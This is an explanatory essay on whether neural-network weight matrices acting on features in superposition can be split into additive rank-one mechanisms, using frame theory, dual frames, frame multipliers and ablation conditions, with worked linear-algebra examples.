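# When superposed neural network weights can be split into additive rank-one mechanisms

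## What does it mean to split a weight matrix into mechanisms?

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network works as an algorithm a person can follow. It writes the network's weights, the numbers learned during training and fixed afterward, as a sum of simple parts, in the hope that each part carries out one identifiable piece of the computation.

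*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) introduced the first method of this kind, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). It gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be spread across many neurons and several layers. But if the fact has its own mechanism, subtracting those weights won't change the network's output on inputs where it doesn't use the fact. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) followed with a method that needs less compute (SPD). *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) introduced a third, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), and applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

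Networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, which creates the same difficulty for all three methods. Researchers disagree about whether the weights that act on these features can be a sum of separate mechanisms, and much of that disagreement is about linear algebra.

### Weights, features and superposition

A weight matrix W with m rows and n columns turns a list of n numbers into a list of m numbers. The input list x holds activations, the intermediate values the network has computed. The output Wx goes to the next step, often a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. In the language model that VPD decomposes, one matrix has 3,072 rows and 768 columns, or about 2.4 million weights.

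A feature is some property of the input that shows up in the activations, such as the text being in French or mentioning a dog. The usual working assumption is that each feature has a direction, a unit vector f_i in the n-dimensional space of activations. If the features are present in amounts a_1, a_2, …, then the activation vector is x = a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + … . In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) stress that this assumption about networks could be false, and that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily.

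An n-dimensional space can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition means that there are more features, N, than dimensions, so the feature directions are linearly dependent and at least some of them overlap. Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition. They trained a small network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five through a ReLU. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually absent, the network stored more than two features in overlapping directions.

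Three features in a plane show why superposition can work. Their directions are arrows of length one on a clock face, pointing at 12, 4 and 8, so each pair is 120 degrees apart. If only the feature at 12 is present, in amount t, measuring the activation along the three arrows gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. The two negative readings are interference, caused by the overlap between directions. A ReLU sets them to zero, which leaves the correct values t, 0 and 0. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement and also points out where it fails. If all three features are present in equal amounts, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, so no decoder can tell "all three" from "none". Superposition is useful when features are rare enough that they seldom occur together.

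A neuron can respond to several features without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features whose directions are perpendicular to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Each neuron responds to both features, but a rotation separates them completely. Superposition depends on the angles between the feature directions, which no rotation changes.

It is much less clear how many features a large model holds. Shi and colleagues report that a dictionary of 34 million directions, fitted to the activations of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, had roughly 12 million in use. That figure describes the fitted dictionary and isn't a count of the model's features.

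### Rank-one matrices

The smallest useful piece of a weight matrix is a rank-one matrix, u vᵀ, where v is a vector in the input space and u is a vector in the output space. Multiplying it by an input x gives u (v·x), so the output is always a multiple of u. The dot product v·x measures how much of v the input contains, and the matrix outputs u scaled by that amount. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, describe this as reading along v and writing along u.

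Take v = (0.6, 0.8) and u = (5, 10). The matrix u vᵀ has rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). Given the input (0.6, 0.8), it returns (5, 10). Given the perpendicular input (0.8, −0.6), it returns zero, because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Now add a second rank-one matrix that reads along (0.8, −0.6) and writes along (5, −5):

```
[ 3  4 ]     [  4  -3 ]     [ 7   1 ]
[ 6  8 ]  +  [ -4   3 ]  =  [ 2  11 ]  =  W
```

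If (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) are the directions of two features, this split is ideal. When only the first feature is present, W returns (5, 10), and so does the first piece alone. Deleting or halving the second piece doesn't change the output. This works because the two directions are perpendicular. In superposition, there are more features than dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular.

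Some mechanisms need more than one rank-one matrix. Rotating a plane by 45 degrees, for example, moves every direction in the plane, but the outputs of a rank-one matrix all lie on one line. The literature therefore distinguishes rank-one components from components. A rank-one component (called a "subcomponent" in the papers) is a single u_c v_cᵀ. A component is one or more rank-one components that act together as a single mechanism, possibly across several matrices.

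### What the methods ask of the parts

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) has a compact list of the requirements, which the APD, SPD and VPD papers develop at more length:

- The parts sum to the original weights.
- On any input, the parts that the network does not need are ablatable in any combination: one can remove them, wholly or partly, in every possible selection, and the output does not change.
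- Each part is as simple as possible.
- On any input, the network needs as few parts as possible.

Dropping any of these requirements allows unhelpful decompositions. Without simplicity, the whole network counts as one component, as Bushnaq and colleagues remark in the VPD paper. Without the demand for few parts, each entry of W could be its own part. Those parts are simple and add up to W, but a typical input needs a great many of them at once. Braun and colleagues make a similar complaint about neuron-by-neuron descriptions, which are fully accurate but needlessly long, and use neurons that each mix several jobs.

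Restricting the parts to rank one does not guarantee that each part is simple either. If two unrelated mechanisms write along the same u, their sum u v_1ᵀ + u v_2ᵀ equals u (v_1 + v_2)ᵀ, which is also rank one, so a single part can contain both. VPD penalizes parts that are needed often to discourage this.

The ablation requirement has an exact form. Each rank-one component c gets a causal importance g_c(x), a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the input x. One then replaces W by

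```
W' = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ,   with each m_c anywhere between g_c(x) and 1
```

and the network should still give the same output for every permitted choice of the factors m_c. An importance of 1 forbids any tampering. An importance of 0 allows the factor to take any value from 0 to 1, independently of all the others. With 100 parts at importance 0 there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways merely to switch them on and off, before counting the partial settings, so the methods cannot check them all. SPD samples the factors at random and VPD also searches for damaging ones.

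The number of rank-one components may exceed the number of rows and columns of W. Bushnaq and colleagues allow this in SPD so that the method can find computations on features in superposition. If a matrix acts on 50 features in 10 dimensions, the decomposition should allow for 50 components, though this doesn't guarantee that 50 suitable ones exist.

### Three strengths of "W splits"

People who say that a weight matrix splits into mechanisms can mean quite different things. Suppose there is one rank-one part u_i v_iᵀ for each feature i. The claim could be that

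- (a) the parts add up to the matrix: W = Σ u_i v_iᵀ;
- (b) each part alone does its own feature's job: when only feature i is present, part i gives what the whole matrix would give, so u_i (v_i·f_i) = W f_i;
- (c) on each input, all the parts belonging to absent features are ablatable in any combination.

The fact that parts sum to a weight matrix is not evidence that they are mechanisms, because every matrix can be split this way in infinitely many ways. Take the W above and choose any two perpendicular unit vectors q_1 and q_2 in the plane. Then W = (W q_1) q_1ᵀ + (W q_2) q_2ᵀ. Rotating the pair gives other exact splits. Choosing the coordinate axes splits W into its columns, with one part writing (7, 2) and the other (1, 11). On the input (0.6, 0.8), those parts contribute (4.2, 1.2) and (0.8, 8.8), so both are needed to produce the correct output, (5, 10). One can also add a new part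 and its negative to any split, as many times as one likes. Cao and colleagues make the general point that the weights alone do not determine which parts correspond to mechanisms the model uses.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) is the best-known member of this infinite family of splits. It uses the perpendicular read vectors for which the write vectors are perpendicular too. Every matrix has an SVD, and it is usually unique, which makes it appealing. For W, its main read vector lies about 70 degrees from the horizontal axis, while the feature direction (0.6, 0.8) lies at 53 degrees. When only that feature is present, both SVD parts respond, with readings of about 0.96 and 0.29. So the SVD can blend two features even when they are perpendicular. Under superposition it cannot give each feature its own part, because it has at most as many parts as the smaller dimension of W. Braun and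 colleagues also say that SVD cannot identify mechanisms in superposition. Researchers have still found interpretable structure with the SVD, although it is computed from the matrix alone, without reference to the features.

Requiring (b) as well as (a) removes most of these splits, but Braun and colleagues describe an exception in an appendix. The first parts could be the weights of expert networks, each good at one of the original network's tasks but built in a way unrelated to the original. The last part would be the original weights minus the weights of all the experts. These parts add up exactly to the original weights, and a single expert is enough for any task, yet the decomposition may have nothing to do with how the original network works.

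The trick works even in a "network" with a single weight of 5, split as 5 = 5 + 5 − 5. The first part alone reproduces the network, so the other two can be deleted together without harm. But deleting only the −5 gives 10, and deleting only the second 5 gives 0, because the two supposedly idle parts cancel each other. Under the stricter condition (c), neither part counts as idle, and the fake decomposition fails. VPD also keeps a leftover part, the difference between W and the sum of its rank-one components, but fixes its causal importance at zero. The leftover must therefore be ablatable on every input, so the other components cannot depend on it.

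If the parts sum to W, then W f_i is the sum of every part's response to feature i. If part i also does its own job alone, as in claim (b), the other parts' responses to f_i must sum to zero. Claim (c) also requires each of those responses to be harmless separately. A response can be harmless because the part's read vector is perpendicular to f_i, which makes the response zero, or because something later in the network, such as a ReLU, removes it. Claim (c) includes the case where all the other parts are ablated completely, so on an input with a single feature it implies (b), at least for the network's final output.

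### The vocabulary of frames

Under superposition the feature directions are too numerous to be perpendicular, and the read vectors of the parts have to cope with that. Mathematicians have a ready-made theory for such crowded sets of vectors. A frame is a set of vectors that spans a space, possibly with more vectors than dimensions. The general definition, as Kużel and Łukasiewicz (2026), in *Operators and POVMs generated by Parseval frames*, state it, asks for two positive constants A and B such that

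```
A |x|²  ≤  Σ (f_i·x)²  ≤  B |x|²      for every x
```

In finite dimensions, this is equivalent to the f_i spanning the space. The lower bound means that no nonzero vector x is orthogonal to every f_i.

The three arrows on the clock face form a frame for the plane. Their Gram matrix, the 3×3 table of inner products between them, has 1 on the diagonal (each arrow with itself) and −1/2 everywhere else. The coherence μ is the largest absolute inner product between two different vectors in the set, here 1/2. Perpendicular vectors have coherence 0, and two copies of the same vector have coherence 1. Three unit vectors in a plane cannot have coherence below 1/2. This follows from the Welch bound, a general lower bound on coherence that Shi and colleagues review.

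A frame is tight when A and B can be equal, meaning that the vectors cover every direction evenly. The clock arrows are tight with A = 3/2. For the 12 o'clock direction, the readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and their squares add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2. *Vector Space and Matrix Methods in Signal and System Theory* (2019) calls this the "Mercedes-Benz" frame, after the car badge. If one measures x along each of the three arrows, scales each arrow by its measurement and adds the results, the sum points in the same direction as x but is 3/2 times as long. With perpendicular unit vectors, the same procedure gives x itself.

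A dual frame corrects the length. It is a second set of vectors h_i, one for each f_i, such that x = Σ (h_i·x) f_i for every x. The dot products of x with the h_i are the coefficients used to rebuild x from the f_i. For a tight frame, the simplest choice is to divide each f_i by the frame constant, which gives h_i = (2/3) f_i for the clock arrows.

Other choices of the h_i work equally well. Adding any one vector s to all three changes the rebuilt vector by (s·x)(f_1 + f_2 + f_3), which is zero because the three arrows sum to zero. Setting s = −(2/3) f_3 makes h_3 zero, so the arrows at 12 and 4 are enough to rebuild any vector in the plane. *A Short Course on Frame Theory* (Morgenshtern and Bölcskei, 2011) works through a similar example with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). One of its dual frames doesn't use the third vector, another uses all three, and there are infinitely many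 more. The dual is unique when the vectors are linearly independent and there are as many of them as dimensions. An overcomplete frame always has more than one dual, so even someone who knew every feature direction would still have to choose the read vectors.

APD, SPD and VPD all assume weight linearity, meaning that the weights equal the sum of the weights that implement each mechanism separately. Braun and colleagues say that whether networks beyond their toy models satisfy this assumption is an empirical question. In 2025, Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of the APD paper, asked whether it holds under superposition and gave an example where it seems to fail, a small matrix acting on three features in a plane.

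## Which matrices are sums of rank-one pieces along given feature directions?

Claim (a), that the parts add up to the matrix, is easy to satisfy. If the feature directions f_i span the input space, they have a dual frame h_i, and every input is x = Σ (h_i·x) f_i. Applying W to both sides gives

```
W x = Σ (h_i·x) W f_i   for every x,     so     W = Σ (W f_i) h_iᵀ
```

Each feature i has one rank-one piece, which reads along h_i and writes W f_i, the output of W when only feature i is present, in amount 1. The argument uses no property of W, so it works for every matrix and every dual frame. If the features don't span the input space, one can choose the h_i inside their span, and the formula then reproduces W on every linear combination of the features.

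The split depends on the choice of dual, which has n(N − n) free parameters, or 400 for 50 features in 10 dimensions. Some duals give pieces that are poor candidates for mechanisms. An example uses the three arrows on the clock face and W = 5I, which multiplies every vector in the plane by 5. The dual h_i = (2/3) f_i gives three pieces, (10/3) f_i f_iᵀ. The dual with h_3 = 0 gives only two pieces, which read along (2/3)(f_1 − f_3) and (2/3)(f_2 − f_3) and write 5f_1 and 5f_2, respectively. When only f_3, the feature at 8 o'clock, is present, both pieces read −1, so they produce the correct output, −5f_1 − 5f_2 = 5f_3, even though neither piece belongs to f_3.

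We can also fix the read vectors and leave the write vectors free. Since x = Σ (f_i·x) h_i also holds, W = Σ (W h_i) f_iᵀ, where the read vectors are the features themselves. So every matrix can be split this way when only the read vectors or only the write vectors are fixed, provided the fixed vectors span their space.

### Fixing both ends

An explanation in terms of mechanisms usually names both ends: this piece detects one thing and writes another. Suppose, then, that piece i must read along a given unit vector h_i (no longer necessarily from a dual frame) and write along a given unit vector g_i. Only its strength m_i is free:

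```
W = Σ m_i g_i h_iᵀ
```

A matrix of this form is a frame multiplier when the g_i and the h_i are both frames. Balazs introduced the general concept in *Bessel, Frame and Riesz Multipliers*. It extends a tool from signal processing, where engineers use such operators as time-varying filters. A multiplier measures the input along each h_i, multiplies each measurement by its own m_i, and adds up the g_i in those amounts. Malonzo and Stoeva (2026), in *Oblique Pseudoinverses of Multipliers*, call these steps analysis, term-wise multiplication and synthesis. The partly ablated matrix Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ that parameter decomposition methods use has the same form.

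Finding the strengths is a linear problem. An m×n matrix is a list of mn numbers, so two matrices have an ordinary inner product: multiply matching entries and add. For two rank-one matrices, this sum factors into a product of two smaller inner products:

```
⟨ g_i h_iᵀ , g_j h_jᵀ ⟩  =  (g_i·g_j)(h_i·h_j)
```

*Hilbert-Schmidt Operators and Frames* (Balazs, 2018) builds an algorithm on this identity. These inner products, taken over all pairs of pieces, form a matrix K, which is the entrywise product of the Gram matrix of the write vectors and the Gram matrix of the read vectors. The inner product of W with piece i is b_i = g_i·(W h_i), the output of W along g_i when the input is h_i. Solving K m = b then gives the vector m of strengths m_i.

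The strengths are unique exactly when K is invertible, that is, when the pieces are linearly independent. If K is not invertible, some nontrivial combination of the pieces adds up to zero, and adding any multiple of it leaves the sum unchanged. Balazs then uses the pseudoinverse of K, which picks the solution whose strengths have the smallest sum of squares. In both cases the result minimizes the squared error over the entries of W, and it equals W exactly when W lies in the span of the pieces.

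Balazs gives a small example without any superposition. The matrix with 3 and 5 on its diagonal splits perfectly along the coordinate axes. Now use the perpendicular directions (0.5, 0.87) and (0.87, −0.5) for both reading and writing. The strengths come out as 4.5 and 3.5, and the best approximation is

```
[ 3.75  0.43 ]                 [ 3  0 ]
[ 0.43  4.25 ]   instead of    [ 0  5 ]
```

The error is about a fifth the size of the original matrix. Two pieces span only a two-dimensional space of matrices, and this matrix isn't in it.

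### More features make the sum easier

The space of m×n matrices has mn dimensions, so at most mn pieces can be linearly independent, which is the number of weights in W. If each piece reads and writes along the same direction, so that g_i = h_i = f_i, then every piece is symmetric. A symmetric n×n matrix is determined by its n diagonal entries and the n(n − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal, so at most n(n + 1)/2 of these pieces can be linearly independent.

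These limits are far above n, the point where superposition begins. In 10 dimensions, the symmetric limit is 55 and the general one is 100, so 50 features can have linearly independent pieces even though their directions are linearly dependent. *Riesz Outer Product Hilbert Space Frames* (Casazza, Pinkham and Tuomanen, 2014) proves that almost every set of up to n(n + 1)/2 directions has independent pieces f_i f_iᵀ. More precisely, an arbitrarily small change to the directions can remove any dependence among the pieces, and a small enough change to a set with independent pieces never creates one. *Signed frames and Hadamard products of Gram matrices* (Waldron and Peng, 2001) gives a related formula for complex vectors. For almost every set of N of them, the entrywise square of the Gram matrix has rank N or n(n + 1)/2, whichever is smaller.

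The pieces also overlap less than the features. When g_i = h_i = f_i, the inner product of two pieces is (f_i·f_j)², so an overlap of 0.1 between two features becomes 0.01 between their pieces. For the clock arrows, K has 1 on its diagonal and 1/4 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 3/2, 3/4 and 3/4, so K is invertible, although the arrows' Gram matrix is not.

If K is close to non-invertible, meaning it has an eigenvalue near zero, small errors in W can cause large errors in the strengths. Casazza and colleagues describe a set that has the maximum number of directions and avoids this problem. They start from the n + 1 corners of a regular simplex, the n-dimensional version of a triangle or tetrahedron, add every pair of corner vectors, and rescale each sum to length one. In 10 dimensions this gives 55 directions, and every eigenvalue of K is at least 1/2.

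In three dimensions, though, the same recipe fails because its six directions come in opposite pairs, and f and −f have the same piece, f fᵀ. Two features in opposite directions therefore can't have separate strengths in this scheme. Another exception is a set made of two different orthonormal bases. The pieces of each basis add up to the identity matrix, so subtracting one sum from the other gives zero. The directions in a trained network aren't random, so a result about almost every set of directions may not apply to a particular network.

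Balazs proved that the strengths are unique if the vectors at one end are independent, even if those at the other end are not, as long as none of the vectors is zero. If its write directions were independent, the 3,072×768 matrix in VPD's language model could therefore carry up to 3,072 features, four times its number of input dimensions, and still have unique strengths. Independence doesn't guarantee that W is a sum of such pieces, because its read vectors must also match the given ones.

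Extra features make claim (a) easier to satisfy, because each adds another rank-one piece to the sum. Three directions in general position in the plane are enough to produce every symmetric 2×2 matrix, including the one that two perpendicular directions could not. Once there are as many independent pieces as the space has dimensions, every matrix in the space can be written as a sum of them, so being able to write W this way is no evidence about W. With more pieces than dimensions, the strengths are no longer unique either. For example, lines through the origin of the plane at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees give four pieces, but the space of symmetric 2×2 matrices has only three dimensions. One can write 5I with strength 2.5 on all four lines, or with strength 5 on the lines at 0 and 90 degrees and zero on the other two.

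A looser scheme allows a separate rank-one piece for every pair of read and write directions. Casazza and colleagues show that these pieces span all square matrices if the read directions and the write directions each span the space, so W can then be any square matrix. With 50 read and 50 write directions in 10 dimensions, there would be 2,500 strengths, one per piece, for a matrix with 100 entries.

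### How strong the pieces can be

The calculation so far fixes the directions and solves for the strengths. Kornelson and Larson, in *Rank-One Decomposition of Operators and Construction of Frames*, fix the strengths and ask whether any directions would work. Their matrix B is positive, meaning that it is symmetric and x·(Bx) is never negative. Let b_1 ≥ b_2 ≥ … ≥ b_n > 0 be its nonzero eigenvalues, the factors by which B stretches vectors along its own perpendicular axes. Let c_1 ≥ c_2 ≥ … ≥ c_k be the desired positive strengths, with k at least n. Unit vectors x_i with B = Σ c_i x_i x_iᵀ exist if and only if

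```
c_1 + … + c_k = b_1 + … + b_n

c_1 + … + c_p ≤ b_1 + … + b_p     for each p from 1 to n − 1
```

The equality comes from the trace, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and also the sum of its eigenvalues. The trace of x xᵀ is |x|², which is 1 for a unit vector, so the strengths must add up to the trace of B. The inequalities limit how much strength can be concentrated in a few dimensions. The p strongest pieces fit into a subspace of at most p dimensions. The part of B inside that subspace has a trace of at least c_1 + … + c_p, because the remaining pieces can only add to it. That trace is at most the sum of B's p largest eigenvalues, because no subspace of p dimensions can contain more of B's trace.

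Kornelson and Larson show that the diagonal matrix with entries 5 and 4 is a sum of rank-one pieces with strengths 3, 3, 2 and 1. Their construction puts the last two pieces along the same direction. For the diagonal matrix with entries 5, 2 and 2, strengths of 4, 4 and 1 have the right total, 9, but no choice of three directions works because 4 + 4 is more than 5 + 2.

### Three features at 120 degrees

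Heimersheim's example asks whether 5I is a sum of mechanisms for three features in a plane. Turn the clock face so that the arrows are f_1 = (1, 0), f_2 = (−0.5, 0.866) and f_3 = (−0.5, −0.866). The matrix multiplies each feature by 5, so it seems natural to give each one a piece of strength 5 that reads and writes along its direction:

```
[ 5  0 ]     [  1.25  -2.17 ]     [ 1.25  2.17 ]     [ 7.5   0  ]
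[ 0  0 ]  +  [ -2.17   3.75 ]  +  [ 2.17  3.75 ]  =  [  0   7.5 ]
```

The sum is 7.5I, half as large again as it should be. Now let the strengths be unknown numbers m_1, m_2 and m_3. Matching the entries of 5I gives three equations:

```
top left:       m_1 + (m_2 + m_3)/4 = 5
bottom right:   3(m_2 + m_3)/4 = 5
off-diagonal:   m_2 = m_3
```

The last two equations give m_2 = m_3 = 10/3, and the first then gives m_1 = 10/3, so this is the only solution. The resulting pieces are the same three that the dual frame h_i = (2/3) f_i gives, so 5I does split in the sense of claim (a). But each piece alone maps its feature to only 10/3 times itself instead of 5 times, which violates claim (b).

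Strength 5 was too much because three pieces of strength 5 have a total trace of 15, while 5I in two dimensions has trace 10. Changing the directions doesn't help, because f fᵀ has trace 1 for every unit vector f. In n dimensions, 5I has trace 5n, so N pieces that sum to it have an average strength of 5n/N, which is 1 for 50 features in 10 dimensions. One feature could still have strength 5, but if all the strengths are positive, every other feature would then have to be perpendicular to it.

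Kornelson and Larson also draw the condition in the plane. Each piece becomes an arrow whose length is the piece's strength and whose angle is twice the angle of its direction. The pieces add up to a multiple of the identity exactly when these arrows, laid tip to tail, return to their starting point. Doubling 0, 120 and 240 degrees gives 0, 240 and 480 degrees, and 480 is the same angle as 120, so the arrows are still 120 degrees apart. Three arrows at those angles can only return to the start by forming an equilateral triangle, so the strengths must be equal, and the trace then makes each one 10/3.

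Less evenly spread features can force a strength to be negative. Balazs writes the identity matrix using the vectors (0.87, 0.5), (1, 1) and (0, −1). After rescaling to unit length, the strengths are 3.15, −2.73 and 1.58, which add up to 2, the trace of the identity. The doubled angles are 60, 90 and 180 degrees, so no arrow points downward and a path with only positive lengths can't return to its start. The sum is exact, but one piece has to subtract part of what the others add, much like the cancellation in 5 = 5 + 5 − 5, which condition (c) excludes. Balazs, Antoine and Gryboś (2013) prove in *Weighted and Controlled Frames* that if each piece reads and writes along a single member of a frame, positive strengths always produce a positive, invertible matrix, so they can't produce other matrices.

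### A rotation needs different write directions

Let R be the matrix that rotates the plane by 90 degrees. The best approximation to R using the same three pieces f_i f_iᵀ is the zero matrix. Since R f_i is perpendicular to f_i, every b_i = f_i·(R f_i) is zero, and because K is invertible, all three strengths are zero too. Adding more features won't help, because R f is perpendicular to f for every f. For a rotation by a smaller angle θ, the best approximation is cos θ times the identity, which at 45 degrees misses half of the matrix's squared size.

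Now rotate the write directions as well, so that g_i = R f_i. The angles between the write vectors don't change, so K stays the same, but each b_i is now 1. The solution is 2/3 for every strength:

```
R = (2/3) [ (R f_1) f_1ᵀ + (R f_2) f_2ᵀ + (R f_3) f_3ᵀ ]
```

If the write directions can be taken from W itself, as W f_i, the sum always exists, because it is the dual-frame expansion again. Requiring such a sum constrains W only if the write directions come from elsewhere, such as the features the next layer uses, and there are too few rank-one pieces to build every matrix.

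The same obstacle appears in infinite dimensions. In *(Non-)Density Properties of Discrete Gabor Multipliers*, Bayer and Balazs study rank-one pieces whose read and write vectors are copies of fixed functions, shifted in time and frequency. A weighted sum of these pieces is called a Gabor multiplier. They prove that some operators are at least a fixed distance from every such multiplier. One example is the Fourier transform, which rotates the time-frequency plane by 90 degrees.

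Even when two matrices both split along the same features, their product may not. On the clock arrows, f_1 f_1ᵀ and f_2 f_2ᵀ are each a single piece. Applying one after the other gives

```
(f_1 f_1ᵀ)(f_2 f_2ᵀ) = (f_1·f_2) f_1 f_2ᵀ = −(1/2) f_1 f_2ᵀ
```

which reads along the second feature and writes along the first. It isn't symmetric, so no combination of the three pieces f_i f_iᵀ equals it. Balazs gives the general formula, in which every piece of one multiplier passes its output to every piece of the other, in proportion to the overlap between the write vector and the read vector. With perpendicular features, the cross terms vanish and the strengths multiply feature by feature. In superposition they generally remain, so where two weight matrices act in sequence with nothing nonlinear between them, splitting each one along its features does not split their product.

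## When can each piece do its own feature's job alone?

Every matrix satisfies claim (a), so only claims (b) and (c) can restrict W. Claim (b) is that each piece alone does its own feature's job, and claim (c) is that the pieces of absent features can be ablated in any combination. The simplest case is a matrix whose output the network uses linearly, so that any change in Wx changes the final output and no later ReLU can remove errors.

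### The average piece delivers n/N of its signal

In the dual-frame split, piece i is (W f_i) h_iᵀ. When only feature i is present, in amount 1, the whole matrix outputs W f_i and piece i outputs (h_i·f_i) W f_i. So h_i·f_i is the share of the output that piece i produces. Claim (b) requires this share to be 1.

The shares have a fixed total. Since x = Σ (h_i·x) f_i for every x, the matrices f_i h_iᵀ add up to the n×n identity, which has trace n. The trace of f_i h_iᵀ is h_i·f_i, so

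```
Σ h_i·f_i = n     for every dual frame
```

*Optimal dual pairs of frames for erasures* (Arati, Devaraj and Mondal, 2024) also contains this trace identity. The N pieces' shares sum to n, so the average share is n/N. With 50 features in 10 dimensions, the average piece delivers a fifth of its feature's signal. The other four fifths of the correct output comes from interference by the 49 pieces that belong to other features.

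For the three clock arrows, W = 5I splits evenly into three pieces, each with coefficient 10/3. When only f_1 is present, piece 1 outputs (10/3) f_1, which is two thirds of the correct 5f_1. Pieces 2 and 3 output −(5/3) f_2 and −(5/3) f_3. Because f_2 + f_3 = −f_1, these add up to (5/3) f_1, the missing third. Deleting piece 2 alone changes the output from (5, 0) to about (4.2, 1.4), so both the direction and the length are wrong.

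Choosing a different dual frame redistributes the shares without changing their total. The dual with h_3 = 0 has shares of 1, 1 and 0, so the first two pieces are complete and the third is zero. Adding the vector f_1 to all three of the original read vectors gives shares of 5/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so piece 1 overshoots its feature's correct output.

Arati and colleagues study these quantities because engineers use frames to protect signals. A sender transmits the coefficients h_i·x, some get lost on the way, and the receiver rebuilds x from the rest. When W is the identity, losing coefficient i has the same effect as deleting piece i. They measure the damage by the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the error matrix. For any frame and dual, the worst single loss does damage of at least n/N, and the clock arrows with h_i = (2/3) f_i attain this minimum. Adding more vectors can make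 each loss do less damage, which helps transmission but makes piece i a worse candidate for the mechanism for feature i, since deleting the piece then removes only a small part of the feature's signal.

Looking beyond dual frames doesn't help if W has no null space, meaning that it sends no nonzero vector to zero. Claim (b) says that u_i (v_i·f_i) = W f_i, so we can rescale each piece to make v_i·f_i = 1 and u_i = W f_i. Claim (a) then becomes W = W (Σ f_i v_iᵀ). Since W has no null space, it cancels from both sides, so the v_i are a dual frame and their shares v_i·f_i add up to n. Each of the N shares is 1, so N = n. Superposition means N > n, so such a matrix can't satisfy both (a) and (b) with one piece per feature.

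### Splits that work by cancellation

A matrix with a null space leaves a loophole. Let W = [1 0], which outputs the horizontal coordinate of its input and ignores the vertical one. The features are again f_1 = (1, 0), f_2 = (−0.5, 0.866) and f_3 = (−0.5, −0.866). One way to split W is

```
[ 1  0 ]  =  [ 1  0 ]  +  [ 0  -0.577 ]  +  [ 0  0.577 ]
```

The outputs are:

| Only feature present | W | Piece 1 | Piece 2 | Piece 3 |
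|---|---|---|---|---|
| f_1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| f_2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| f_3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Each piece alone gives the right answer for its own feature, so (a) and (b) both hold with three features in two dimensions. Yet pieces 2 and 3 are negatives of each other, and both read the vertical coordinate, which has no effect on the output of W. When only f_2 is present, deleting pieces 1 and 3 together leaves the output correct, but deleting only piece 1 gives 0 and deleting only piece 3 gives −1.

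All three pieces of [1 0] therefore count as causally important on f_2 by the standard Bushnaq and colleagues set for VPD, even though W is a single rank-one matrix.

Every matrix with more columns than rows has a null space. In each layer of VPD's language model, one matrix maps 3,072 inputs to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its input space have no effect on its output. Cancelling splits exist for any W with a null space, as long as W sends no feature to zero and every set of n features is linearly independent. To see why, note that claims (a) and (b) are linear equations for the read vectors. They have a solution exactly when every matrix L that makes all the f_i eigenvectors of LW also makes the N eigenvalues, one for each feature, add up to the trace of LW. Because there are more than n features and any n of them are linearly independent, LW has to be a multiple of the identity.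 If W has a null space, that multiple is zero, so the eigenvalues and the trace are all zero and the condition holds. If W has no null space, some L gives LW = I, and the condition fails because the eigenvalues add up to N while the trace is n.

An extra part can produce the same effect even when W has no null space. For the clock arrows, the three pieces of strength 5 sum to 7.5I, and adding a fourth part, −2.5I, brings the total back to 5I. On f_1, the fourth part cancels what pieces 2 and 3 contribute.

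### What ablation in any combination requires

Claim (c) closes the loophole. The following result is derived here from standard linear algebra rather than taken from one of the cited papers. Suppose that

- W = Σ u_i v_iᵀ, with one piece for each feature;
- W f_i is nonzero for every feature;
- when only f_i is present, all the pieces except piece i are ablatable in any combination.

Then v_j·f_i = 0 whenever j ≠ i, the feature directions are linearly independent, and N is at most n. The proof has four steps:

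1. On the input f_i, delete only piece j. The output changes by (v_j·f_i) u_j, so this vector must be zero.
2. On the input f_j, delete every piece except piece j. The remaining output is (v_j·f_j) u_j, which must equal W f_j. Since W f_j isn't zero, neither u_j nor v_j·f_j can be zero.
3. Because u_j isn't zero, step 1 gives v_j·f_i = 0.
4. Suppose c_1 f_1 + … + c_N f_N = 0. Taking the dot product with v_j removes every term except c_j (v_j·f_j), so c_j = 0. This holds for every j, so the features are linearly independent, and n dimensions have room for at most n independent vectors.

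The cancelling split of [1 0] passes step 2 and fails step 1.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the three arrows represent red, green and blue. A dark red, with red in amount 1/3 and no green or blue, has the same activation vector as a salmon color with red in amount 1 and green and blue in amounts 2/3. No piece can respond to green but not to red or blue, because it would have to output zero for the dark red and something nonzero for the salmon, and it receives the same vector for both.

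Letting the pieces have a higher rank doesn't help. If feature i has a component A_i of any rank, the same deletions imply that A_j f_i = 0 for j ≠ i and A_j f_j = W f_j. Applying A_j to c_1 f_1 + … + c_N f_N = 0 then gives c_j W f_j = 0, so c_j is zero as before. VPD's always-ablatable leftover part doesn't help either, because it has to send every feature to zero. If the network uses a matrix's output linearly, the extra rank-one components that Bushnaq and colleagues allow in SPD cannot give every feature in superposition a separate component that meets condition (c).

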